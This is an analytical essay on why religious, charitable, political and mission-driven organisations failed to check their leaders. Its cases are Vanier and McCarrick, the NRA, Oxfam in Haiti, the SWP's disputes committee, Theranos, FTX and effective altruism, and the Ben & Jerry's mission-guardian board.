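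When Vanier applied for ordination in 1975, the Vatican still had its file, and the Church refused him. One of those opposed was a cardinal who had investigated Philippe in the 1950s and feared that Vanier might copy him. The file gave the Church enough reason to keep Vanier out of the priesthood, but the young women who came to Trosly-Breuil for spiritual guidance knew nothing about it.

L'Arche had few ways to find out for itself what Vanier was doing. He held every important post at Trosly-Breuil until about 1980, and Michel and colleagues found no outside control and no real internal check for years afterwards. In his leadership courses, Vanier taught that the limits on a leader's power depend mainly on the leader, who should pray, listen to others and attend to his "little inner voice". Many of L'Arche's leaders connected their faith in Vanier, God and L'Arche so closely that they found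 it hard to doubt one without doubting the others.

L'Arche's later leaders wanted the truth but took years to reach it. A church investigator who looked into Philippe in 2014 and 2015 identified nine victims but never questioned Vanier. The first complaint about Vanier himself reached L'Arche in December 2014, from a woman who asked to stay anonymous and didn't want L'Arche to use her account. After another woman came forward in 2016, the leaders repeatedly asked Vanier to explain himself, and he told them as little as possible. They turned to outside investigators only after a further complaint in March 2019. Banerjee (2023) wrote in *Report finds that L'Arche co-founder Jean Vanier sexually abused 25 women* that the commission found no sign of a cover-up. The leaders had some good reasons for going slowly, such as their promises of confidentiality and the Dominicans' refusal to open their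 archives, and they were also questioning a man they loved.

L'Arche now directs people with information about abuse to a listening service outside its operational structures, according to L'Arche's *The Study Commission presents its report on Jean Vanier and Thomas Philippe* (2023).

### Asking bishops about a bishop

Theodore McCarrick was archbishop of Newark, New Jersey, and later a cardinal and archbishop of Washington. In 2019 the Vatican dismissed him from the priesthood after finding him guilty of sexual offenses involving minors and adults. The Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, then published a study of how he had risen so far, drawing on its archives and more than 90 interviews (Holy See, 2020).

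In October 1999 the archbishop of New York summarized the allegations against McCarrick in a letter that soon reached Pope John Paul II. One priest said that McCarrick had tried to engage in sexual activity with him, anonymous letters accused McCarrick of pedophilia, and McCarrick was known to have shared beds with seminarians at a beach house. The Pope asked his ambassador in Washington to find out whether the allegations were true, and the ambassador wrote to four New Jersey bishops. Three of them sent back inaccurate and incomplete information.

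In August 2000 McCarrick wrote to Pope John Paul II's secretary that he had never had sexual relations with anyone. The Pope believed him and appointed him to Washington that November. According to the Holy See, John Paul II's years in communist Poland probably influenced him, because he had seen people there use false allegations against bishops to discredit the Church. His suspicion was reasonable there, but it made him slow to believe the true accusations from New Jersey.

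Other reasons for the decision had little to do with faith. The Pope had known McCarrick since the 1970s and valued his work. No victim had complained directly to the Vatican. The one priest who accused McCarrick of sexual misconduct had abused two teenage boys, so officials thought him unreliable, and they had no signed statement from him.

Under the next pope, Benedict XVI, the Vatican had more information about McCarrick but still did little. Archbishop Carlo Maria Viganò, then an official there, suggested in memos of 2006 and 2008 that the Church could open a formal case against McCarrick, whom only the Pope could judge because he was a cardinal. Benedict's officials instead appealed to McCarrick's conscience and asked him to keep a lower profile. They didn't forbid him to minister in public, and he went on travelling and working. The Church finally removed him after the Archdiocese of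 New York learned in 2017 of an allegation that he had abused a minor and investigators judged it credible.

Viganò says he warned Pope Francis about McCarrick in 2013. The Holy See found no records to support this and says the evidence about their conversations conflicts. It also says that in 2012 Viganò failed to carry out an inquiry into McCarrick as instructed. Francis ordered the investigation after Viganò publicly accused him (The Tablet, 2020).

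The Vatican was again judging itself, since the Secretariat of State had drawn up the report, as Parolin (2020) explained in *Statement of Cardinal Pietro Parolin, Secretary of State*. Parolin led the Secretariat, and the report covered his own handling of McCarrick. It is therefore most believable where it embarrasses the Church, as in its account of the three bishops and of a pope whom the Church has since declared a saint. Its findings in favor of officials still in their posts deserve more caution.

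In May 2019 Francis issued a law on such cases, *Vos estis lux mundi* ("You are the light of the world"), which he made permanent in 2023. It requires priests and members of religious orders to report sexual abuse and cover-ups, and forbids retaliation against those who do. When someone accuses a bishop, the Vatican normally authorizes the metropolitan, the archbishop who heads the local group of dioceses, to investigate. He may use lay experts but doesn't have to. He sends his findings to the Vatican, which decides what to do.

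The law makes people more likely to report information, but it usually leaves the inquiry to another bishop. In 2000, McCarrick was the metropolitan for New Jersey. If the law had existed then, the most senior of the other bishops there would ordinarily have investigated him, unless Rome chose someone else.

### Faith or self-protection?

One way to judge whether religious belief explains a failure is to ask what an unbeliever in the same job would have done. An unbelieving lawyer could easily have told the Southern Baptists not to ask for details. An unbelieving celebrity could have sued his accuser and settled with a nondisclosure agreement. Both measures protect money and reputation, and any large organization might use them.

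Faith explains more about the people who had little to lose. Vanier's parents didn't depend on Philippe for a salary, but they thought the charges against him were slander. When one woman tried to tell the abbot of a monastery about Vanier, the abbot, who knew him, said she was fantasizing. Judy Farquharson, whose complaint reached L'Arche in 2016, had thought for years that the fault lay in her own spirituality. Self-protection mostly stopped complaints after they reached an office, but reverence could stop one before the woman had decided that anything was wrong.

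Secular institutions have failed in many of the same ways. In 2016 reporters at the Indianapolis Star revealed that USA Gymnastics had kept complaint files on more than 50 coaches and often hadn't alerted the authorities. Its officials had dismissed allegations as hearsay unless a victim or a victim's parent signed them. These practices closely resemble the Baptist list and the Vatican's treatment of the priest who hadn't signed a statement. Also in 2016, Janet Smith, a retired judge who investigated the BBC's handling of the television presenter Jimmy Savile, reported that he had abused 72 people in connection with his BBC work. Staff had been afraid to complain about stars, whom they saw as more valuable than themselves.

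Hidden files and untouchable leaders therefore don't require religion, but these comparisons can't show that religion adds nothing. Gymnasts and their parents can also be devoted to a coach, so USA Gymnastics isn't a clear example of an organization without belief. Case counts don't settle the question either. In 2017 an Australian royal commission reported that almost 60 percent of the survivors it heard in private had been abused in religious institutions, but those survivors had volunteered to speak, and churches had run many of the country's schools and children's homes.

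Self-protection and sincere belief need different remedies. Rules can limit self-protection. Guidepost, for example, recommended that Southern Baptists restrict nondisclosure agreements in abuse cases unless the survivor asks for one. A rule does less for someone who sincerely thinks that nothing is wrong. Cecilia, a woman whom Philippe abused at L'Arche, didn't realize that anything was wrong until 1980, when she met Donna Maronde Varnau, who had confronted him a few years earlier. Varnau asked her bluntly whether she prayed with him naked, and told her that this didn't come from God. Cecilia never went back to him for guidance.

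## How did charities and political groups fail to check their leaders?

The inquiries into religious scandals did not show which checks usually prevent wrongdoing. Research on theft from American charities comes closer to showing this because it includes charities that reported no theft.

### Theft at American charities

Since 2008 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has required charities to disclose on a public form any significant "asset diversion" they discovered during the year. The term covers theft and any other unauthorized use of a charity's assets. A diversion is significant if it exceeds $250,000, 5 percent of the year's receipts or 5 percent of total assets.

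*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) examines 764 diversions that charities disclosed for 2008 to 2012. It matches each case with a charity of similar size, in the same field and year, that had disclosed none. The charities with diversions were weaker on ten of eleven features of governance. For example, 52 percent had an outside audit, compared with 67 percent of the others.

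Charities with one of these features often have others, so Harris and colleagues also tested all eleven at once. Seven were still linked to fewer diversions. Four were an outside audit, a conflict-of-interest policy, a board that reviewed the tax form before the charity filed it, and managers employed by the charity rather than an outside firm. The other three were sources of money whose providers tend to watch how a charity spends it: government grants, municipal bonds, and gifts that donors had restricted to a particular use. The last four showed no clear link: an audit committee, a written whistleblower policy, the share of independent directors, and the absence of family or business ties among the people in charge.

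The result for independent directors is weak evidence about boards of believers. The IRS counts a director as independent if he draws no salary from the charity, earns no more than $10,000 from it as a contractor, and has no reportable dealings with it, himself or through his family. The treasurer who excused the well-digging charity's director would probably qualify, as would the two friends who agreed with her. Boards in both groups also averaged more than 80 percent independent directors, so there was little difference to measure.

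Harris and colleagues report that a diversion was 38 percent less likely at charities with bonds, 38 percent less likely at those with government grants, and about 35 percent less likely at those with audits. The finding for grants depends on an adjustment for complexity. Before this adjustment, 46 percent of charities with diversions had government grants, compared with 33 percent of those without. The researchers measured complexity by counting a charity's types of income, which included government grants.

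Charities' own disclosures also miss some fraud. In an earlier study of frauds that had reached the newspapers, 10 percent of the charities had failed to disclose them properly. As with accounting fraud at companies, badly run charities probably also detect less, so good checks may help more than these figures suggest. Differences in detection could also explain the result for whistleblower policies. A policy that works should deter some thieves and expose others, and the two effects could cancel out. Alternatively, many charities may have a policy that nobody uses. The form records only whether a policy exists, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

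The disclosures also reveal little about leaders. In half of them, organizations blamed an insider, who might have been a cashier or the chief executive, and in 38 percent they identified nobody. The disclosures also omit tainted money that organizations received, such as gifts to some charities from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, covers 2,402 cases from around the world. The investigators who worked on the cases submitted them. Nonprofits made up 10 percent of the cases and had the lowest median loss of any type of organization, $69,000, compared with $120,000 at private companies. This doesn't show that charities are safer, since investigators chose which cases to submit and a small charity has less to steal.

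The thief's rank made a much larger difference. Across all organizations, the median loss was $50,000 when an ordinary employee stole and $475,000 when an owner or executive did. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Whistleblowers who bypassed formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, as Ruth did. Even after a fraud was uncovered, the board heard about it in only 25 percent of cases. Nonprofits that trained their employees to recognize fraud caught it after a median of 8 months, compared with 18 months at those that didn't. However, charities that pay for training probably have other good checks.

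### The National Rifle Association

Wayne LaPierre ran the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights group in the United States, for three decades. Unlike most charities, the NRA has voting members, who elect its board. But the board had 76 seats. A director on a board that large has little reason to think his questions will change anything, and a leader can leave the real work to a few friendly committees.

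Oliver North, a retired Marine officer and conservative commentator, became the NRA's president in 2018. The president chairs the board, but Wayne LaPierre, as executive vice president, held the power. In 2019 North asked for an outside review of the bills from the NRA's main law firm, which he put at about $24 million over 13 months. The firm called his account inaccurate. LaPierre told the board that North was trying to extort him into resigning by threatening to release damaging information. North said he was acting for the NRA's benefit, but he had a conflict of interest because he was earning a large salary from the NRA's advertising agency, which the NRA was suing for access to the agency's records.

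North lost the presidency that April, and the board re-elected LaPierre unopposed. In August three directors resigned, saying the leadership had taken away their committee posts after they asked about spending. Some of the information had therefore reached people at the NRA with the power to act, but most of them sided with LaPierre.

Journalists and a state official did more to check the NRA's leaders. A 2019 investigation by The Trace, a news outlet that covers guns, found that a small group of insiders and vendors had extracted millions of dollars from the NRA's budget (The Trace, 2024). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who supervises charities chartered in the state, drew on those findings when she sued the NRA in August 2020 and asked a court to dissolve it. A federal judge in Texas ruled that the NRA had acted in bad faith when it tried to escape the case there (AccurateShooter,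 *New York Jury Finds Wayne LaPierre Liable for Misuse of Funds*). In March 2022 a New York judge refused to dissolve the NRA but let the rest of her lawsuit continue.

LaPierre announced his resignation just before the trial began in January 2024. He admitted in testimony that he had mishandled NRA money and benefited from improper travel and expense arrangements. The Trace reported that some of these arrangements had lasted for decades. In February the jury ordered him to repay almost $4.4 million and the former finance chief to repay $2 million. The jury also found that the NRA had omitted or misrepresented information in its tax filings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

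ABC 17 News' *NRA found liable in corruption case* reports that the jury found the NRA had no appropriate whistleblower policy, and that it had failed to investigate complaints or had retaliated against eight people who raised concerns. The NRA answered that James had dropped half of her whistleblower allegations for lack of evidence before the jury deliberated, according to Shooting Sports USA's *NRA Responds To New York Trial Verdict*. Its lawyer also argued that the NRA was the victim of officers and vendors who acted in secret. That may be partly true, but it would mean that 76 directors missed arrangements that lasted decades.

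In July 2024 the judge barred LaPierre from any paid post at the NRA for ten years. He refused to appoint an outside monitor, which he thought would be costly and might intrude on the group's political speech. Instead, he had the two sides negotiate changes to the NRA's governance, and his final judgment that December ordered reforms. By then, NRA members had elected four candidates who had campaigned together for reform in the 2024 board election.

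### Oxfam in Haiti

Oxfam GB, the British member of the international aid confederation Oxfam, had about 550 staff in Haiti after the earthquake of January 2010. On July 12, 2011, a senior employee told the charity's investigators in Britain that foreign staff were regularly using prostitutes in Oxfam housing. The employee also alleged sexual harassment, fraud and nepotism. A second employee then accused the country director, who ran the Haiti program, of using prostitutes in his Oxfam-funded residence.

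Oxfam acted quickly once its head office knew. Its investigators interviewed 40 witnesses. By September the charity had dismissed four employees, and three more, including the country director, had resigned. Some of the staff under investigation had bullied and threatened a witness, according to DW's *Staff bullied witness* (2018).

But the information had taken about a year to reach head office. The country director knew in 2010 of allegations that three foreign employees were using prostitutes, and the allegations don't appear to have gone beyond the managers in Haiti. In 2011 he admitted using prostitutes himself. Complaints therefore usually went through a man who might have had his own reason to keep them quiet.

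Oxfam let the country director resign, with what it called "a phased and dignified exit", on condition that he cooperate with the rest of the investigation. Oxfam GB's *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee* describes what the charity then told outsiders. On August 25 its lawyers wrote to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They reported that nine employees had faced disciplinary procedures and that Oxfam had dismissed some for misconduct including inappropriate sexual behavior and bullying. They also said there had been "no allegations, or evidence, of any abuse of beneficiaries". Four days later the regulator replied that it had no concerns. In September Oxfam told the public and the British government, a major donor, that staff had abused their power, bullied colleagues and brought the charity into disrepute. On legal advice,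 Oxfam left the specifics out of its press release.

By the time the lawyers wrote, Oxfam had received two emails from someone who claimed to be a 13-year-old Haitian girl. She alleged that two men who worked for Oxfam had beaten and used her, and that their boss had had sex with her 12-year-old friend. Bulman (2019), in *Oxfam failed to act on reports its workers were raping girls*, recounts that Oxfam suspected the emails were fake and didn't pass them to the police. Former trustees said they never knew about the emails. Oxfam used "beneficiary" to mean someone who received its aid directly, so the lawyers' sentence may have been accurate in that narrow sense, but it would not have told a regulator that Oxfam had received an accusation of child abuse five weeks earlier.

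The full story came out in February 2018, after The Times obtained Oxfam's internal report. The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry and published its findings in June 2019. It concluded that Oxfam's reports to donors and the regulator had not been "as full and frank" as they should have been, partly because the charity wanted to protect its reputation and relationships with donors. It also found that Oxfam appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior staff and had not followed up adequately on whether any victims were minors. The Commission judged that some of the failings amounted to mismanagement and gave Oxfam an official warning for them. It found no evidence of a cover-up and banned no trustees, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019).

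Andrew Hind, a former chief executive of the Charity Commission, thought the Commission had been unfair to Oxfam. In *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam*, Hind (2019) argued that few charities would have investigated faster. Oxfam's code of conduct didn't clearly forbid what the country director had admitted, since managers had concluded that paying for sex was legal in Haiti. Without the director's cooperation, Oxfam might have been unable to remove the others. Hind added that the emails did turn out to be fake, and that Oxfam's chief executive had answered them as if they were real.

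This defence is more convincing about the dismissals than about what Oxfam disclosed. In August 2011 its managers suspected the emails were fake but couldn't be sure, and two children might have been in danger. Even on Hind's account, a committee of trustees received the investigation report only on September 30, five weeks after the country director had left, and the full board had it by October 17, so the trustees could only review decisions managers had already carried out.

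Oxfam's trustees later faced the opposite accusation, that they had treated a leader too harshly. They removed the chief executive, Halima Begum, in December 2025. About 70 employees had reportedly signed a letter asking them to investigate her leadership, according to the Chartered Governance Institute. Oxfam said that an outside review had found "substantive and very serious concerns". Begum denies the criticisms and says the trustees never showed her the review's findings. In October, she had made a whistleblowing complaint against the board's chair. The chair's spokesperson told Devex that he had stepped back from discussions of her grievance against him, and that the board dismissed her some weeks after his term ended.

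Civil Society's *Trustees acted ‘in good faith’ over CEO’s departure, Oxfam-commissioned review finds* (2026) reports that an employment lawyer hired by Oxfam concluded that the trustees had acted in good faith over the chief executive's departure. The regulator's own examination matters more because Oxfam commissioned the lawyer's review. Civil Society's *Commission reveals Oxfam concerns under review as part of compliance case* (2026) reported in March that the Charity Commission had an open case on the charity's leadership and governance.

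### A rape allegation before a party committee

The Socialist Workers Party (SWP), a British Trotskyist party, was the largest group on the country's far left in 2013. A young female member had accused one of its leaders, whom the press called "Comrade Delta", of sexual assault. The New Statesman (2014) dates the accusation to 2010. The party's disputes committee later heard the case as an allegation of rape. He denied the allegation, and no court has ruled on it.

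Party members had elected the committee, but it consisted largely of the accused man's colleagues. According to *SWP rape and democracy crisis*, an account by the rival group Workers Power, the committee told the party's conference in January 2013 that the charge was "not proven". Delegates approved the report by 231 votes to 209, with 18 abstentions.

Days later the website Socialist Unity published a redacted transcript of the conference session. A former far-left activist who blogs as A Very Public Sociologist (2013) read it and argued that the committee's close ties to the accused man should have disqualified it. According to the transcript, the accused man had seen the woman's statement before the hearing, but she had not been allowed to see his. The blogger also reported serious unease about the committee's questions.

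The party's leaders defended the procedure in the Socialist Workers Party's *Statement by SWP Central Committee* (2013). They called the case an internal matter in which they had promised everyone confidentiality. They said that the transcript had become public against the woman's wishes, and that she had chosen not to go to the police. They also pointed to sex abuse cover-ups in mainstream institutions and called the attacks on the party a travesty of the truth. Alex Callinicos, the editor of the party's journal, later wrote that the case was especially hard for an organization that prided itself on opposing every form of oppression.

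Some of this defence is reasonable. A woman may have good reasons not to go to the police, and publishing the transcript exposed her to attention she hadn't asked for. But the defence doesn't explain why people who knew the accused had to judge him. A company that wanted to keep such a complaint private could have hired an outside lawyer. The SWP saw the courts as part of the system it wanted to overthrow, so comrades seemed the natural judges. Those senior enough to serve were likely to know the accused, who was one of the party's leaders.

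Hannah Dee was on the Central Committee, the party's leadership body, when the allegations first arose. She later wrote that "defending the party became synonymous with defending the leadership", and then with defending the accused man. Peter Manson reported her contribution in the Weekly Worker, a far-left paper.

Members who objected had little success within the party. In *Why I am resigning*, Walker (2013), a journalist on the party's newspaper, blamed the case for the expulsion of four members before the conference. More resignations followed. That autumn, several members of the journal's editorial board publicly rejected the leaders' version of events in *The politics of the SWP crisis* (Wolfreys, 2013). The leaders replied that their critics were trying to nullify the January conference's democratic decisions. By then, Callinicos noted, most of those who had campaigned hardest online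 had left to form a new group. Their exit damaged the party but left the Central Committee with fewer opponents.

### Who finally acted?

| Organization | Who knew early | Who made it public | Who imposed consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Rifle Association | Insiders who questioned bills | The Trace, 2019 | Attorney general, jury and judge |
| Oxfam GB | Managers in Haiti | The Times, 2018 | Oxfam, on the staff in Haiti; the regulator, on Oxfam |
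| Socialist Workers Party | Disputes committee and Central Committee | Members who leaked the transcript, 2013 | Members who resigned |

Official bodies had the strongest powers in these cases, but they relied on information from others. The Charity Commission closed the Oxfam case in four days when it had only the charity's letter, and reached very different conclusions once it had the internal report and more than 7,000 items of evidence. The attorney general drew partly on journalists' work. Nobody with comparable authority supervised the SWP, and the complaint never reached a court.

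Members' votes achieved less in the SWP than they had among Southern Baptists. Baptist messengers voted on whether outsiders should direct an inquiry, after years of newspaper investigations. SWP delegates voted before the transcript became public, and they had to decide whether to accept a finished verdict on a man many of them knew. A vote for an investigation is easier to win because members don't yet have to decide that a respected leader is guilty.

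Outside critics of an ideologically motivated organization often also oppose its cause, which gives members a reason to dismiss them. James was a Democrat who had campaigned on investigating the NRA. Some of the politicians who criticized aid charities like Oxfam already wanted to cut foreign aid, and the SWP expected hostility from newspapers it regarded as capitalist. Members were often right about the critics' motives, but the expense claims and the emails were still worth checking.

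The NRA case suggests one way to limit the problem. State attorneys general have considerable power over nonprofits, and those of California and Delaware have since used it to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. James, however, had to persuade a judge and a jury. The judge rejected her attempt to close the NRA, but the jury accepted most of her evidence about its leaders and ordered LaPierre to repay the NRA.

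## How did mission-driven companies fail to check their leaders?

Investors lose money when a company's leader deceives them, so they have a stronger reason to check the leader than most donors or party members do. But investors put a combined total of more than $2.5 billion into Theranos, a blood-testing company, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and got almost no power over the founders. At the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a board responsible for protecting the company's social mission did defy the owner but lost.

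### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, to run medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. She promised that cheap, early testing would spare families from losing people too soon. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, says she told her staff she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe should leave.

By 2014 investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, along with a former defense secretary, retired military commanders and former senators. They could judge whether the army might buy the company's blood-testing device. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, but none of the directors had made a career in laboratory testing, so they could not judge whether the device worked.

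Expertise might not have been enough to check Holmes. Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor of chemical engineering who had taught her, sat on her company's early board and remained one of her firmest supporters.

The directors also had little power to act. In 2013 Holmes obtained 100 votes for each of her shares, which gave her more than 99 percent of the vote. Shultz later testified that the board never took votes, because Holmes would do whatever she decided anyway.

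According to Carreyrou, two executives warned an earlier board in 2008 that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive and called her in to tell her, but after two hours with her they changed their minds. She soon fired both executives.

Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, and Erika Cheung joined Theranos in 2013, soon after university. They saw the company's device give inconsistent results, and saw colleagues discard readings that didn't fit. In April 2014 Tyler sent Holmes his analysis. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, replied with insults, and Tyler resigned. Cheung took her own concerns to Balwani and also left. The two then explained the problem to George over dinner, a chance few employees get with a director. He answered that medical helicopters and operating rooms were already using the device, a false claim he had heard from Holmes,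 the person they were accusing.

In 2015 Theranos suspected that Tyler was talking to Carreyrou. Tyler went to his grandfather's house to discuss it and learned that two of the company's lawyers were waiting upstairs. They pressed him to sign a statement, and he refused. His parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs. Cheung received a letter threatening to sue her, sent to an address that almost nobody knew. She wrote to the federal regulator of medical laboratories anyway. Its inspectors arrived that September, and in January 2016 the regulator told Theranos that problems at its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not patients, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

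Theranos is only a partial example of an ideologically motivated organization. Holmes demanded belief from her staff, but she seems to have wanted her directors mainly for their reputations and connections. One of them, George Shultz, may have supported her more out of fondness than because of any view he held about blood tests.

### FTX and the charities it funded

Sam Bankman-Fried belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He planned to get rich and give the money away. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019, and several of his closest colleagues came from the movement. FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed its customers, because he had let Alameda spend their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023,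 and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

John Ray, who had overseen Enron's liquidation before taking over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Investors had bought more than $1.8 billion of FTX's shares without getting a seat on its board. Some insiders did object. A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that FTX had paid more than $25 million to settle with seven whistleblowers.

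Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no sound basis in his moral philosophy, which judged acts by their consequences. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. If she was right, he is a clear case of someone justifying a crime by the good he expected it to do.

Some leaders of the effective altruism movement had received warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2018 several managers and about half the staff left Alameda after a dispute with him. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had told leaders, including the philosopher William MacAskill, that he was untrustworthy, ignored ordinary business practice and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Some of those who heard this took it for a typical quarrel at a start-up. FTX didn't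 open until 2019, so the first warnings can't have described the theft of its customers' money, but the conduct they did describe was reason to have a board oversee him.

None of these leaders could have fired Bankman-Fried, but they could have declined his money or withheld their praise. In March 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was thinking of buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill answered, citing as evidence of his character that he was dedicated to humanity's long-term future, a cause the two men shared.

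The movement's leaders also held positions at both the funder and the recipient of some grants. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money, while he was a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed many of the movement's best-known projects. MacAskill, another trustee, advised the fund. In fairness, professional investors with far better access to FTX also missed the fraud, and a charity can't audit its donors' businesses.

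Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. That finding does not show whether the charity's leaders handled the earlier warnings well. The charity published only a summary of the investigation, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Britain's Charity Commission opened its own inquiry in December 2022 and later concluded that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's funds. In 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and the fund in 2022. It also decided to let its projects become separate organizations.

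After the breakup, no single group of trustees oversees so many projects, but the movement has more boards to fill. In 2025 and 2026, reformers inside the movement who had talked with about 30 founders, executives and board members described its charities as good at following the law and allocating money, but often weak at overseeing leaders and tracking results. Their examples were invented, though they were willing to bet that such things had happened within the past year. In one, a director keeps missing targets and nobody notices because nobody conducts appraisals. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and the failures are mild compared with FTX. But a board that never appraises its leader will have no practice at doing so if a dishonest one takes over.

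### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened their first ice cream parlor in Vermont in 1978 and soon began campaigning on public issues. When the multinational Unilever bought their business, Ben & Jerry's, in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls its directors mission guardians, people with the power to override investors to protect an organization's purpose.

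Independent directors held nine of the board's 11 seats, and Unilever's appointees held two. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them asked. They had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably thought would damage it. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom the staff reported. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, saw the board as permanent, saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

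The arrangement lasted two decades without an open break. The directors say that in 2008 they objected to Unilever's plan to close a Vermont factory, and Unilever dropped it.

The board then turned to Israel, where a businessman named Avi Zinger had held the license to make and sell the ice cream since the late 1980s. He also sold it in the occupied West Bank. The directors later sued in the company's name, and Ben & Jerry's *Verified Complaint* (2022) describes a slow decision, with complaints from 2013, visits to the region, a special committee in 2018, and a finding in May 2021 that West Bank sales were inconsistent with the brand. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

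The announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this line against the directors' wishes, and they publicly disowned it. Fried and Reiter point out that Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so the company probably couldn't leave the West Bank without also leaving Israel.

Unilever first said that it had always recognized the board's right to make decisions about the social mission. But at least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him what he needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December, and the sales continued, as The Forward's *Unilever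 wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* recounts.

The dispute soon resumed. The settlement required Unilever to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. Unilever rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that the rejection was reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and silencing Ben & Jerry's statements about Gaza. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into The Magnum Ice Cream Company.

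### Can mission guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually worry that the guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees who own shares all push for profit and nobody rewards a guardian for resisting them. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that a company can tie a manager's pay to its profits but can't reward guardians for benefiting society, because it has no comparable measure of that benefit. If investors can't replace the guardians either, nothing corrects one who misjudges how the world will react or mistakes a personal cause for the mission. Such a guardian may harm investors and also set back the mission, which they call "double trouble". In their account, the Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever billions of dollars and turned Zinger from a licensee into an owner. They see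 OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a second case.

For investors, they suggest a "kill switch" like Anthropic's, which lets a supermajority of stockholders remove the guardians. They admit that this makes the guardians more likely to do too little, and they don't claim to know which arrangement is better for society.

Fried and Reiter's sample is tiny. They know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with those investors' interests. They leave out companies such as Patagonia, which has a mission but no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation has aims close to those of its investors. The guardians were safe from removal at only two of the three companies, and both of those had a crisis. But if such arrangements failed only half the time, there would still be a one-in-four chance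 that both would fail. The Ben & Jerry's board had worked tolerably for 20 years before it failed. Fried discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

The cost to investors is also uncertain. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had just published disappointing results, and one of the news stories that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, but the headline they cite links his exit to a failed deal and an activist investor's arrival. The states' decisions to sell are better evidence, because the states gave the boycott as their reason.

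### Who defeated the mission?

The directors blame Unilever for the outcome. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which they filed in court jointly with the company's charitable foundation, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, alleges that Unilever supported their decision and then sold the rights without their consent. It also alleges that Unilever later threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they called for a ceasefire in Gaza, and that Peter ter Kulve, then head of Unilever's ice cream business, told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, "You need to fix your board." Unilever denies censoring the company, as Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

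The two accounts are compatible. The directors started a fight, and Unilever won it by using powers the directors didn't have. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may not have understood the limits of their power. If so, the case shows that guardians can attempt too much, but it is poor evidence that these guardians had too much power. They could announce that sales would end, but they couldn't stop the owner from selling the rights. Of the four conditions, their decision failed the one that requires it to survive the reaction. Stronger guardians might have enforced it, with larger losses for Unilever's investors.

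The two sides also disagree about whether the decision fell within the company's mission. Fried and Reiter note that the 2000 agreement tied the board to the company's "historical" social mission, and that the priorities listed at the time included sustainability, philanthropy and growth hormones in milk. The company's charter also described the mission as "nonpartisan". The directors respond that the company sold a "Peace Pop" in 1988 to protest against Cold War military spending, and two years later co-sponsored a newspaper advertisement against the coming war with Iraq. The agreement allowed the company's objectives to evolve if they stayed consistent with that history, so either reading is possible.

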